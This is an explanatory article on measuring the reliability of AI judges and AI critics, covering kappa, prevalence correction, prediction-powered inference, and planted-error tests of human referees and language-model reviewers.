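The judge agrees with the annotators on 88 replies, which sounds good, but a judge that passed everything would agree on 90. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for agreement that would arise by luck. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if both sides kept their overall rates but gave out labels at random, then

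κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₑ is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so κ = 0.06 / 0.18 = 0.33. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is what the judge that passes everything gets.

Kappa does not show which kind of error the judge makes. In this example the judge has a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 93%, so it misses most flaws. Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. A judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80% has a kappa of 0.70 if half the cases are flawed and 0.40 if a tenth are. The tester therefore needs the sensitivity, the specificity and the proportion of flawed cases as well as kappa.

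Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judge models in March and April 2026. On MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot replies in which experts picked the better reply or called a tie, every model agreed with the experts 79% to 85% of the time, but kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. The agreement figure leaves out the pairs that experts called ties, while kappa apparently includes them, so the low kappas may mostly mean that the models are bad at recognising ties. The researchers attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because with three equally common labels chance agreement is a third, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77.

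The same research shows how a judge can be reliable without being valid. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, almost always gave the same verdict when shown a pair again (a test-retest score of 0.992). But when the researchers showed each pair in both orders, it favoured one position 69% of the time. The researchers had set the models to answer with as little randomness as possible, so a high repeat score was nearly guaranteed and is weak evidence of quality. They recommend validating judges by swapping the order of the replies as well as repeating the test.

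Asking a model for several verdicts and taking the majority doesn't help much, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-1.7B on LLMBar, a set of paired replies designed to mislead judges. A single verdict was right 46.3% of the time, a majority of three 47.5% and a majority of five 48.2%, all below the 50% expected from guessing.

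The kappa a judge should reach before deployment depends partly on how well people agree with each other. Yang and colleagues compared the best judge with individual annotators on two datasets. On PandaLM, which has broad pairwise comparisons, the annotators reached a kappa of 0.92 and the best judge 0.75. On a set of technical questions, the annotators reached 0.56 and the best judge 0.62. The judge could replace an annotator on the technical questions without much loss of agreement, though matching people who often disagree is a low standard.

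### Correcting an observed rate

An editor might need to know only what share of OpenAI's unformalised manuscripts contain errors, not which ones. If a judge flags half of them, its own mistakes distort that figure, but she can correct it if she knows how often the judge is wrong. Rogan and Gladen published this method in 1978 for diagnostic and screening tests.

Let θ be the true share of flawed manuscripts. The judge flags the flawed ones at a rate equal to its sensitivity and the sound ones at a rate equal to one minus its specificity, so the observed rate *p* is

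*p* = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms in θ gives

*p* = θ × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and therefore

θ = (*p* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for AI judges. With a sensitivity of 0.90, a specificity of 0.80 and an observed rate of 50%, the estimate is 0.30 / 0.70, or 43%. But suppose the real manuscripts are harder to judge than the labelled ones, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity on them are 0.70 and 0.60. The correct estimate is then 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%. The table shows both cases for 1,000 manuscripts.

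| Sensitivity and specificity in use | Flawed manuscripts | Flawed and flagged | Sound but flagged | Total flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.80 | 429 | 386 | 114 | 500 | 77% |
| 0.70 and 0.60 | 333 | 233 | 267 | 500 | 47% |

The editor sees 500 flags either way, and she can't tell from the judge's output which row applies. The correction assumes that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity in use as it had on the labelled cases. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature journals, relies on this assumption. Its judge sorted 65,704 pairs of review items into similar and dissimilar, and the researchers corrected the result using the judge's sensitivity (61 out of 70) and specificity (91 out of 94) on labelled pairs. They list the assumption of constant accuracy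 across all pairs as a limitation.

The correction also fails when the judge is weak or the labels are few. The denominator shrinks as sensitivity and specificity fall, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that small errors in either can then change the estimate greatly. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the specificity for one catalogue was estimated from only three labels, and three of its four corrected rates were negative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that monitored customer transactions handled by AI agents and caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect that people found. In one batch it flagged nothing, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, so no formula could have recovered the defect rate from its output.

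Even with a good judge, the number of labels limits how precise the estimate can be. If the 0.90 and 0.80 were measured on 100 flawed and 100 sound manuscripts, the 95% interval around 43% runs from about 36% to 50%, no matter how many manuscripts the judge reads. Experts could get an interval at least as narrow by labelling 200 manuscripts picked at random, without using the judge.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out when an LLM judge is worth using. A judge that is equally accurate on flawed and sound cases must be right at least 85% of the time before its corrected estimate is better than one made directly from the same number of labels. At 90% accuracy, the corrected estimate is better only when the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested was good enough on votes from Chatbot Arena, a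 site where users choose between replies from two anonymous models, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

They also tested the correction on the Chatbot Arena votes, treating the users' choices as the truth. GPT-4.1-mini's raw verdicts gave wrong win rates for each of six models. The correction reduced the average bias to about zero, and its 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, though they were 18 to 27 points wide. The labelled votes were a random tenth of the same data, so the judge's accuracy could hardly differ between the labelled and unlabelled votes, and the test shows that the method works when that assumption holds.

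### Mixing a few labels with many verdicts

*Prediction-powered inference* is a related method that corrects the judge's average error directly, without estimating sensitivity and specificity. Suppose the judge flags 50% of 10,000 manuscripts. Experts label a random 200 of them and find 44% flawed, where the judge had flagged 52%. The judge overstated the rate by 8 points on the sample, so the estimate for the whole set is 50 − 8 = 42%. A refined version, PPI++, chooses how much weight to give the judge:

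estimate = labelled rate + λ × (judge's rate on all cases − judge's rate on labelled cases)

With λ = 1, this is the calculation above. With λ = 0, the judge's verdicts drop out and the result is the experts' 44%, which is sensible if those verdicts are mostly noise.

Prediction-powered inference needs a labelled sample with the same share of flawed cases as the full set. Suppose a tester makes half the labelled set flawed, to get enough examples of both kinds. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 flags 55% of it, which is 5 points too high. In use, only 10% of the manuscripts are flawed, and the judge flags 27%. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the 5 points and reports 22%, more than double the true share, while the older Rogan–Gladen formula gives the correct 10%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations and prefer the Rogan–Gladen formula for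 that reason. But their simulations kept the judge's sensitivity and specificity fixed, and those may well change if the cases change.

Both methods are safe if the labelled cases are a random sample of the cases in use, because the labelled cases then cannot differ systematically from the rest. An editor cannot get such a sample when the cases are unverifiable, because experts would have to settle every manuscript in it.

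### Stable verdicts that miss real changes

Most research on AI judges checks whether a verdict stays the same when only the wording or layout changes. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that a judge giving the same verdict to everything would pass this test. They also measured whether verdicts change when the quality does.

The researchers made small edits to sentences from scientific text. Some edits changed only the formatting, the tone or the order of clauses. Others made the sentence claim more than its evidence supported, for example by extending a result from one river basin to all basins, or by deleting "may". Three annotators, who did not know which sentence had been edited, judged whether the edit had strengthened the claim. The researchers kept 246 edits that a majority agreed had strengthened the claim and 96 that had not. They dropped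 two kinds of padding because the annotators could not agree about them.

Seven AI judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it on only 31.9% of the substantive ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, at 56%, and Llama 4 Scout worst, at 9%. The judges noticed more often when a claim was extended to new situations (38%) than when it was made more certain (26%). They caught the removal of a hedge such as "may" only 21% of the time, though a careful referee would treat such a removal as a serious fault in a paper.

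These figures probably understate what judges can do. The judges were mostly small, cheap models. The researchers also set each judge's cut-off so that it ignored at least 90% of the harmless edits, and a looser setting would have caught more of the harmful ones but also raised more false alarms. Edits of two or three words are also a hard test, and a judge that misses a deleted "may" could still tell a good essay from a poor one.

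### What a rule that cannot read would score

Chen's team also tested how much of a public benchmark a program could get right from surface features alone. They gave it each reply's length, punctuation, formatting and number of hedging words, and had it guess which of two replies was labelled as better. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Benchmark | Source of the labels | Surface features alone |
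|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | human votes | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | which reply the builders designed as better | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | the same | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | the same | 54.7% |

RewardBench's builders tried to prevent this by ensuring the better reply was never the longer one. According to Chen and colleagues, the better reply is still sometimes longer in the released set, but it is shorter in 59.7% of pairs, so a judge that always chose the shorter reply would beat chance. RM-Bench did best because its builders wrote every reply in three styles, so a judge could not identify the better reply from its style.

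Surface features alone can produce 67% agreement on MT-Bench, so that score is no evidence that a judge understands anything. Norman's best judges reached 85%, which puts surface features about halfway between chance and the best models. On RewardBench the leading judges choose the accepted reply about 95% of the time, which no surface rule explains. People may also have good reasons to prefer longer, better-organised replies, in which case these features are partly signs of quality. Norman's team found almost no correlation between a reply's length and any judge's verdict on MT-Bench, which is odd if the human votes depend on length. Formatting may matter more than length, or the two measurements may not be comparable.

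### Statistics borrowed from examinations

Researchers have started to evaluate AI judges with statistics that educational testers developed to measure the reliability of exams. These statistics are attractive because several of them need no answer key.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use a model that examiners fit to students' answers in order to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. Here the text under judgement takes the student's place, and each wording of the judge's instructions takes the place of a question. The chance that a text *j* gets a score of at least *k* under wording *p* is

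P(score ≥ *k*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α*ₚ*(θ*ⱼ* − β*ₚₖ*)))

where θ*ⱼ* is the text's underlying quality, β*ₚₖ* is how good a text must be to have an even chance of reaching score *k*, and α*ₚ* is how sharply that wording separates good texts from bad. If a judge is consistent, adding a typo, a line break or a few synonyms to its instructions should barely change how its scores relate to quality.

The researchers tested seven models from 2024 and 2025 as judges on 20 rating criteria, 14 for text and six for images. A judge passed a criterion if its measurements varied by no more than 10% between wordings and at least 70% of the variation in its quality estimates reflected the texts rather than uncertainty. GPT-4o passed six text criteria, and no model passed any image criterion. More detailed instructions often made the text judges more consistent. When GPT-4o rated the naturalness of a dialogue,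 its variation between wordings fell from 28% to 10% with more detailed instructions, and to 1% when it also reasoned step by step. GPT-4o-mini, however, became less consistent with the step-by-step version.

The 70% requirement is a doubtful test of the judge. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, objects to Choi's reading of a low value as a sign that a model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge", because the value also falls when the texts are all about equally good. The same range restriction weakens the link between licensed doctors' scores and their patients' outcomes.

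Zhu demonstrates the problem with 210 short answers to science questions. He built the answers himself, so he knew which of the ten points on its checklist each answer contained. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked the checklists and was wrong on 4.7% of the points. Zhu then computed three statistics that testers use for exams, once from the model's marks and once from the correct ones.

| Statistic | What it measures | Claude Haiku 4.5's marks | Perfect marks |
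|---|---|---|---|
| KR-20 | how far the ten points rise and fall together across answers | 0.522 | 0.523 |
| Dependability index | how far scores lie from the pass mark, relative to error | 0.52 to 0.74 | 0.54 to 0.68 |
| Livingston–Lewis accuracy | how often a pass or fail matches the one a much longer checklist would give | 0.75 to 0.88 | 0.75 to 0.85 |

The ranges cover pass marks from four to seven points. A flawless marker gets about the same values as the model, so none of these statistics isolates how well the judge marks. They depend mainly on the bank of answers. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.7%, Zhu moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 by changing only how varied the answers were. The model's pass-or-fail decisions agreed with those based on the correct marks 90% to 96% of the time, which a tester could not have learned from any of the three statistics.

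Zhu advises counting a judge's errors against known answers. In his data the model was lenient, accepting 10.4% of points that were missing from an answer and rejecting only 0.1% of points that were present. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, and a tester could rewrite those lines. The data cover one model and 13 usable questions, so the exact rates are a poor guide to other judges, but comparing a judge's marks with the correct ones takes little effort wherever a tester already has an answer key.

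### New models and old validations

The best judges have improved a great deal on tasks with correct answers. In JudgeBench, a judge picks the correct reply of two in subjects such as mathematics and coding. The 32 judges that came with the benchmark scored between 54% and 84%, according to *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026). In Norman's runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 96.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 95.6%, a difference of three pairs out of 350, which could easily be chance. Both models have since been superseded. Their scores may be somewhat inflated, because the benchmark is public and its answers could have entered the models' training data.

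Some recent models scored lower. GPT-5.4 scored 81% and GPT-5.4-mini 70%, although Norman's team had switched off the step-by-step reasoning that these models normally use. A judge can also do well on one benchmark and poorly on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. The MT-Bench scores are so close that small differences change the order, and MT-Bench measures preferences while JudgeBench measures correctness.

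A newer or larger model is not reliably a better judge. Yang's team tested four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model on four datasets, comparing each model with the next in its series. Of 18 comparisons, only two showed a gain that remained significant after correction for the number of tests, both from the smallest Qwen3 to the next size. No MiniMax release was detectably better than the one before, and the largest difference in accuracy was about two points. On PandaLM, the largest Qwen3 scored 76.9% and the smallest 77.9%, though the largest has 19 times as many parameters. The tests could have missed small gains, since some datasets had only a few hundred items. Larger models changed their verdicts less often when the order of the replies was swapped, but MiniMax-M2.7 still did so in 14.7% of cases.

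A team that replaces its judge cannot assume that the old accuracy figures still apply, even as a lower limit. The judge may also change without the team's knowledge because, as Norman and colleagues note, companies sometimes update a model without changing its name. Testing a new judge on the existing labelled set takes little work, since the labels don't change.

The old labels are also no longer enough when the judge stays the same but the models it judges change. A newer model may make mistakes that are harder to spot, or write in a style the judge favours. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that a team can reuse the same sensitivity and specificity figures across several models only if the judge's error rates are the same on all of them. Checking this requires fresh labels on the new model's output.

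*When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), which examines how language models set up high-stakes risk predictions, shows what validating a judge involves. When the researchers added five newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, they kept the same judge but labelled 105 more responses themselves, spread over every model, subject and type of prompt. They chose this sample before seeing any of the judge's verdicts, and added 45 responses picked for being difficult to score. When Anthropic replaced Claude Sonnet 5 with Sonnet 5.5, the researchers labelled 21 more. A sample of 21 is enough to reveal that a judge has stopped working on the new model, but not that its accuracy has declined modestly. Even if the judge had agreed with the researchers on all 21, the true agreement rate could plausibly have been as low as 84%.

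## Planted errors as tests of human reviewers and AI critics

Labelling a few dozen short responses is feasible, but labelling a whole manuscript would mean listing every fault in it, which nobody can do reliably. Chauvin's experts kept the job manageable by judging only nine items per report. Another option is to plant an error, which means inserting a flaw into a piece of work to see whether an evaluator finds it. The tester still doesn't know the manuscript's other faults, but she knows that a reviewer who doesn't mention this one has missed it.

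Planting errors measures how many of the inserted flaws a reviewer catches. It doesn't show whether the reviewer's other comments are right, and a reviewer who objects to every sentence will find every planted error. The method suits *AI critics*, language models that write out the faults they find in a piece of work, because a tester can give them hundreds of altered papers, while a human referee will read only a few.

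### How to plant an error

The tester needs to start with sound work, because a critic that reports a serious existing flaw instead of the planted one will seem to have failed. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) started from 623 papers that the International Conference on Machine Learning had accepted in 2025. It used only papers that had first appeared online after January 2025, because a model that saw the original in training could notice the change without judging the science. A tester can also write the manuscript herself. Baxt and colleagues did this in 1998, when *Annals of Emergency Medicine* sent 203 referees a fictitious paper containing major and minor errors (KevinMD, 2013).

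The next step is to insert the error. For FLAWS, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each listed a paper's main claims, then rewrote one or more passages to undermine a claim while keeping the text coherent. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) instead worked from a list of error types, such as flipped signs, false claims, circular reasoning and reversed causality. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) first used errors so basic that the models found almost all of them, so he also deleted text from psychology papers, including a sentence that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

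The tester then has to check that each error is real, because a good critic loses marks for rightly ignoring a change that leaves the paper correct. Xi's team judged 110 of 118 sampled errors valid. The other eight restated assumptions or drew attention to limitations the paper already had. Nguyen's team judged 33 of 40 errors valid, five ambiguous and two not errors. If that sample is typical, a perfect critic might score only 83% to 95% on the team's test.

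The error must also not be too easy to spot. The table shows how many errors Xi's team had left after each check.

| Errors remaining | Written by GPT-5 | Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 9,154 | 4,025 |
| After removing invalid errors | 9,105 | 4,008 |
| After removing errors the model called too easy | 1,722 | 3,373 |
| After removing errors that did not fit the original text | 1,358 | 2,971 |
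| After removing errors the model then found | 632 | 1,560 |
| In papers that still compiled | 468 | 1,287 |

GPT-5 rejected 81% of its valid errors as too easy, and Gemini rejected 16%. Each model then searched the altered papers, knowing they contained an error. GPT-5 found 53% of its remaining errors and Gemini found 47%, and the researchers removed those too. They kept one error per paper, 713 in all. Any critic's score on these errors depends heavily on how many easy ones the researchers removed.

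Finally, the tester scores the critics. In FLAWS, each critic read the altered paper and returned up to ten passages, most serious first. A length limit stopped critics from highlighting the whole paper. An error counted as found if one of the passages closely matched the affected text, or if a language model judged that it did. This method's verdicts matched those of human annotators in 246 of 253 cases. However, a critic could get credit for pointing at the right passage for the wrong reason. Nguyen's team also required an explanation that described the planted error.

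### What referees found in weakened papers

The *BMJ*, a British medical journal, ran a large trial of this kind on human referees. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that the trial randomly assigned 607 referees to one of two kinds of training or to a control group. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, the researchers put nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers that had already been accepted. Between 418 and 522 referees reviewed each paper. On average they found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30%.

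*Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) describes two kinds of training, a workshop and a self-teaching package, both about what editors want and how to appraise a randomised trial. Both trained groups then found significantly more major errors than the control group, but the difference had disappeared six months later (ASAPbio).

An editor might still use planted errors to choose referees, provided that the scores reflect lasting differences between people. On the first paper, the standard deviation of the scores was 1.9. If every referee had the same 29% chance of finding each error, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.4, so the referees did differ. A formula from educational testing called KR-21 estimates how reliable such scores are. With *n* planted errors, a mean score of *m* and a standard deviation of *s*,

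reliability = *n*/(*n* − 1) × (1 − *m*(*n* − *m*)/(*ns*²))

= 9/8 × (1 − 2.58 × 6.42/(9 × 1.9²)) ≈ 0.55

This means that a referee's score on one paper with planted errors should correlate at about 0.55 with their score on another like it. Such a score is a much better guide than the credentials that Callaham and Tercier tested, which barely beat guessing, although they used credentials to predict editors' ratings rather than detected errors. The 0.55 could be too low, because the formula treats all nine errors as equally hard, or too high, because a referee who was short of time that week would have missed several errors at once.

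The scores may also reflect how much a referee bothers to write down. Fiona Godlee and colleagues ran an earlier trial at the *BMJ*, published in 1998. Richard Smith, a former editor of the journal, later described what was apparently the same trial, in which 300 referees were sent a paper with eight planted errors and none spotted more than five. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, was one of the 300. She wrote in a letter to *Times Higher Education* that she had listed three fatal flaws, told the journal that the paper would probably never be publishable, and offered a fuller review, which the editors never requested. She is sure that many referees would have done the same. If so, the error counts understate how many errors the referees could have found.

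Greenhalgh is right that a referee who finds three fatal flaws has done what the editor needs. Stopping at that point may explain why referees who rejected a paper listed few errors, but it can't explain the results for the other referees in the later *BMJ* trial. They had no fatal flaw to stop at, yet they found fewer errors than those who recommended rejection. Fewer than 40% of them noticed that a paper's method of assigning patients to treatments was biased, a basic flaw in a randomised trial, compared with over 60% of those who recommended rejection. An editor who uses such a test should therefore record whether the referee found any fatal flaw as well as how many errors they listed.

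### An AI critic trained on planted bugs

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used planted errors to train and test CriticGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 meant to find faults in computer code. Contractors put subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. They were asked to check that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, including on whether each one caught the bug.

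Planting bugs made critiques easier to rate. A contractor reading a critique of ordinary code may not know whether an obscure complaint is right or whether the critic has missed something worse. Contractors agreed more often about which critiques were better when they had a description of a known bug. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse, although GPT-4 rather than people judged that comparison.

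Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than contractors paid to review the code. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example. They wrote fewer comments than the models and sometimes did not know the software library used in the code. The researchers expect that some people could beat the models, so the comparison is with typical paid reviewers rather than the best.

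The researchers also tested CriticGPT on natural bugs, which ChatGPT had produced by itself and a contractor had pointed out during ordinary work. These were usually less serious than the planted bugs and easier for people to find, partly because the researchers included only bugs that somebody had already caught. Contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs, but preferred CriticGPT's only 63% of the time on natural ones. Testing only on planted bugs would have overstated the models' advantage over people, though a set of bugs that people had already caught probably favours people.

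The choice of bugs could also change which critic looked better. CriticGPT normally chose its critique from 28 candidates, using an automatic quality score plus a bonus for length. Without that selection step, it still missed far fewer planted bugs than ChatGPT, but its critiques of code with natural bugs could be less thorough. This was partly because it was more cautious and made fewer claims, and partly because ChatGPT had received more training. Compared with a ChatGPT that had a similar amount of training, CriticGPT without the selection step did better on natural bugs too.

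McAleese's team also gave CriticGPT answers that a contractor had rated flawless, mostly on subjects other than code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again using the critique, and in 24% of these cases found a fault that substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor rated supposedly flawless answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly low rating. CriticGPT probably found natural errors that people had missed, but some of the gap may arise because the critiques persuaded reviewers, and because the 24% covers only answers in which the critic reported a problem.

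### AI critics of research papers

A research paper is much longer than the pieces of code in the CriticGPT tests, and its errors can depend on passages many pages apart. GPT-5 did best of the five models that Xi's team tested on FLAWS. The planted error was among its ten suggestions in 39.1% of papers, among its first three in 19.2%, and its first suggestion in 9.0%. These figures are a poor guide to how many ordinary errors GPT-5 would catch, because the test excluded the easy ones. GPT-5 found 31% of the errors it had written itself, after missing all of them in the earlier search. It may have got lucky, but the scoring was also more lenient the second time, and the model read the finished paper instead of its source code.

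Nguyen's team planted errors in papers from eight subjects, including genomics, econometrics and pure mathematics. Their main results cover 24 papers. The best critic was OpenAIReview, an open-source program that reads a paper one passage at a time and keeps a running summary. It comes from the University of Chicago, where most of the team works, not from OpenAI. Running on GPT-5.5, OpenAIReview caught 71.6% of the errors (95% interval 65.6% to 76.9%). GPT-5.5 caught 59.8% when simply asked to review the whole paper.

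The type of error mattered as much as the program. OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 caught 85% of errors in experimental design or analysis, 83% of false claims and 70% of errors in reasoning, but only 47% of small changes to formulas. The same critic would have scored lower on a test with more formula errors. The test may also favour AI critics in general. A language model chose and wrote the errors and another checked them, so, as Nguyen's team acknowledges, they may be mistakes that language models notice easily.

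Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 with extended reasoning caught 71, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 52, and Reviewer3, a commercial reviewing service, caught 30. Litvak ran these three systems in June 2026, and newer models have appeared since, so the figures are probably out of date. He checked only some of the planted errors by hand.

The close match between 71 and 71.6% is partly luck, because the two tests used different types of error and each set its own difficulty. The ranking of the critics is better evidence, since GPT-5.5 beat Anthropic's latest model in both tests and Reviewer3 did badly in both, catching 26.5% of errors in Nguyen's. But Reviewer3 makes only a handful of comments per paper, which puts it at a disadvantage in any test that counts detections.

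Critics also often caught errors that other critics missed. The six models that Nguyen's team ran in OpenAIReview together caught 83.3% of the errors, and Litvak's systems together caught 93 of 100. Running the same model three times, however, found nothing new in Litvak's test. The seven errors that all of Litvak's systems missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, along with details of the plan they had registered in advance. A careful referee would ask for this information, because without it a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published the one that worked.

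Neither Litvak nor Nguyen's team gave the altered papers to human referees, so nobody knows how people would have done on them, and 71% for an AI critic against 30% for the *BMJ*'s referees doesn't show that AI critics are better. Planted errors also don't test how well a reviewer judges a paper's overall contribution and novelty. When Nguyen's team compared AI comments with human reviews of unaltered papers, people wrote 80% of the comments on those subjects, although they wrote only 39% of all comments.

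### Planted errors and real ones

Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, tested the same AI reviewing system on planted errors and on real ones. For the planted errors, a language model mapped how the claims and evidence in each of 257 papers depended on each other, so that the researchers could insert 1,164 contradictions at different distances from the main claims. Their system, running on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, caught more than 70% of the contradictions of a main claim in at least one of four reviews. Contradictions of less important points were harder to catch.

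The researchers used another model, o3, to decide whether a review had found the contradiction. It recognised only 86.8% of the reviews that had found it but almost never credited one that hadn't, so the Rogan–Gladen correction would raise a measured detection rate of 70% to about 81%.

The real errors came from papers that their authors had withdrawn from arXiv, a public preprint server, with a comment explaining why. The system found 16% of these errors if its criticism had to match the author's comment exactly, and 26% if a similar complaint was enough. The looser standard is probably fairer, because the comments can be vague. One said only that Lemma 9 had a flaw. The system had questioned whether Lemma 9 was correct, but o3 did not count this as an exact match.

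The drop from over 70% to 26% has several possible causes. Teo's team suggests that planted errors are easier to find. Human readers thought that 34% of a sample of 50 contradictions did not fit the surrounding text, which could have made them easier to spot. The system was designed for AI papers, which contained the planted errors, whereas the withdrawn papers were mostly in theoretical mathematics and physics. Mistakes that survive until after publication are also usually subtler than a contradiction of a main claim.

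Son and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called SPOT from real errors, which avoid the suspicion that planted errors look artificial. According to Xi and colleagues, it contains 91 errors in 83 papers, taken from withdrawn arXiv papers and from PubPeer, a website where readers report problems in published work. People checked and labelled each error by hand. An author who withdraws a paper because of an error has little reason to invent the error. PubPeer comments are weaker evidence, because the commenter may have misread the paper.

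Real errors also have drawbacks as test items. Many arXiv papers never went through peer review, so they may contain other mistakes, and a critic that reports one of those gets no credit. A model may also have read about the error in training or find the withdrawal comment online, so Teo's team turned off their system's web search for this test. Labelling is slow and expensive, and with only 91 errors, the difference between a critic that finds 40% of them and one that finds 50% could easily be chance.

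SPOT is also limited to errors that somebody noticed, a weakness it shares with OpenAI's withdrawn preprints and the natural bugs in the CriticGPT tests. A tester can plant errors that are harder to notice, but she has to guess how hard to make them.

Evidence on human referees is no clearer. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which referees found a fifth of the natural reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials, whereas referees at the *BMJ* found about 30% of the planted errors. But a missing detail in a report is a different kind of fault from a biased experiment, and referees may think it too minor to mention.

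### Estimating how many errors remain

Planted errors can also help estimate how many genuine errors a piece of work contains, including those nobody has found. Harlan Mills, an American software engineer, proposed this in the 1970s for computer programs, and it is often called *error seeding*. Suppose the tester plants *S* errors and the reviewer finds *s* of them, along with *n* genuine errors. If genuine errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewer has found the same share of both. With *N* genuine errors in total,

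*n*/*N* = *s*/*S*, so *N* = *n* × *S*/*s*

Suppose an editor plants ten errors in a long manuscript, and a referee finds seven of them along with 14 genuine errors. If the referee found the same share of the genuine errors as of the planted ones, the manuscript contained 14 × 10/7 = 20 genuine errors, and six remain.

If genuine errors are harder or easier to find than planted ones, the editor should divide the 14 by the share of genuine errors that the referee finds. The table shows how much this changes the estimate.

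| Share of genuine errors found | Estimated genuine errors | Still undiscovered |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, the same as for planted errors | 20 | 6 |
| 90%, if planted errors are harder | 16 | 2 |
| 26%, if planted errors are much easier | 54 | 40 |

The last row uses the rate at which Teo's system found errors in withdrawn papers. The referee's report would be the same in all three cases, so the editor cannot tell which row applies. She could plant errors that resemble the real ones the referee has already reported, but those were easy enough for the referee to find.

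Ten planted errors are also too few for a precise estimate. A referee who finds seven of ten could have a true detection rate from about 35% to 93%, so even if planted and genuine errors are equally easy to find, the manuscript could have between 15 and 40 genuine errors. If the referee finds 70 of 100, the range narrows to about 18 to 23. An editor can plant 100 errors in a large program, or spread them over many papers, but 100 is too many for a single manuscript.

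Litvak suggests a version of this to estimate which kinds of error are common in real papers. If critics catch 10% of the planted errors of one type, the researcher multiplies the number of genuine errors they find of that type by ten. This allows for some types being harder to find than others, but it assumes that a planted error is as easy to find as a genuine error of the same type. It also fails for types that no critic catches, as Litvak acknowledges, because there is nothing to multiply.

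### Counting false alarms

The seeding formula needs the number of genuine errors found, so somebody has to check which of the reviewer's other comments are right. Litvak did not do this, and the estimate depends heavily on it. With extended reasoning, GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers and caught 71 of the 100 planted errors, leaving about 441 other comments. If all of them were right, the formula would give about 441 × 100/71 = 621 genuine errors, or 62 per paper, which is hard to believe of published psychology papers. If one in ten were right, it would give about six per paper.

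The number of comments also changes which critic looks best.

| System in Litvak's test | Planted errors caught, of 100 | Comments on the ten papers | Comments per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extended reasoning | 71 | 512 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.5, no extended reasoning | 66 | 704 | 10.7 |
| Refine.ink, a commercial service | 57 | 305 | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 52 | 227 | 4.4 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | 4.2 |

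Reviewer3 caught the fewest errors but made the fewest comments per error caught. An editor who has to read every comment might prefer it, while an author checking a paper before submission might prefer GPT-5.5. Together, the 11 systems in Litvak's ranking caught nearly all the planted errors, but they made 3,641 comments, or 364 per paper, though many must be duplicates. A comment that doesn't match a planted error may still be correct, so these ratios measure reading time rather than accuracy.

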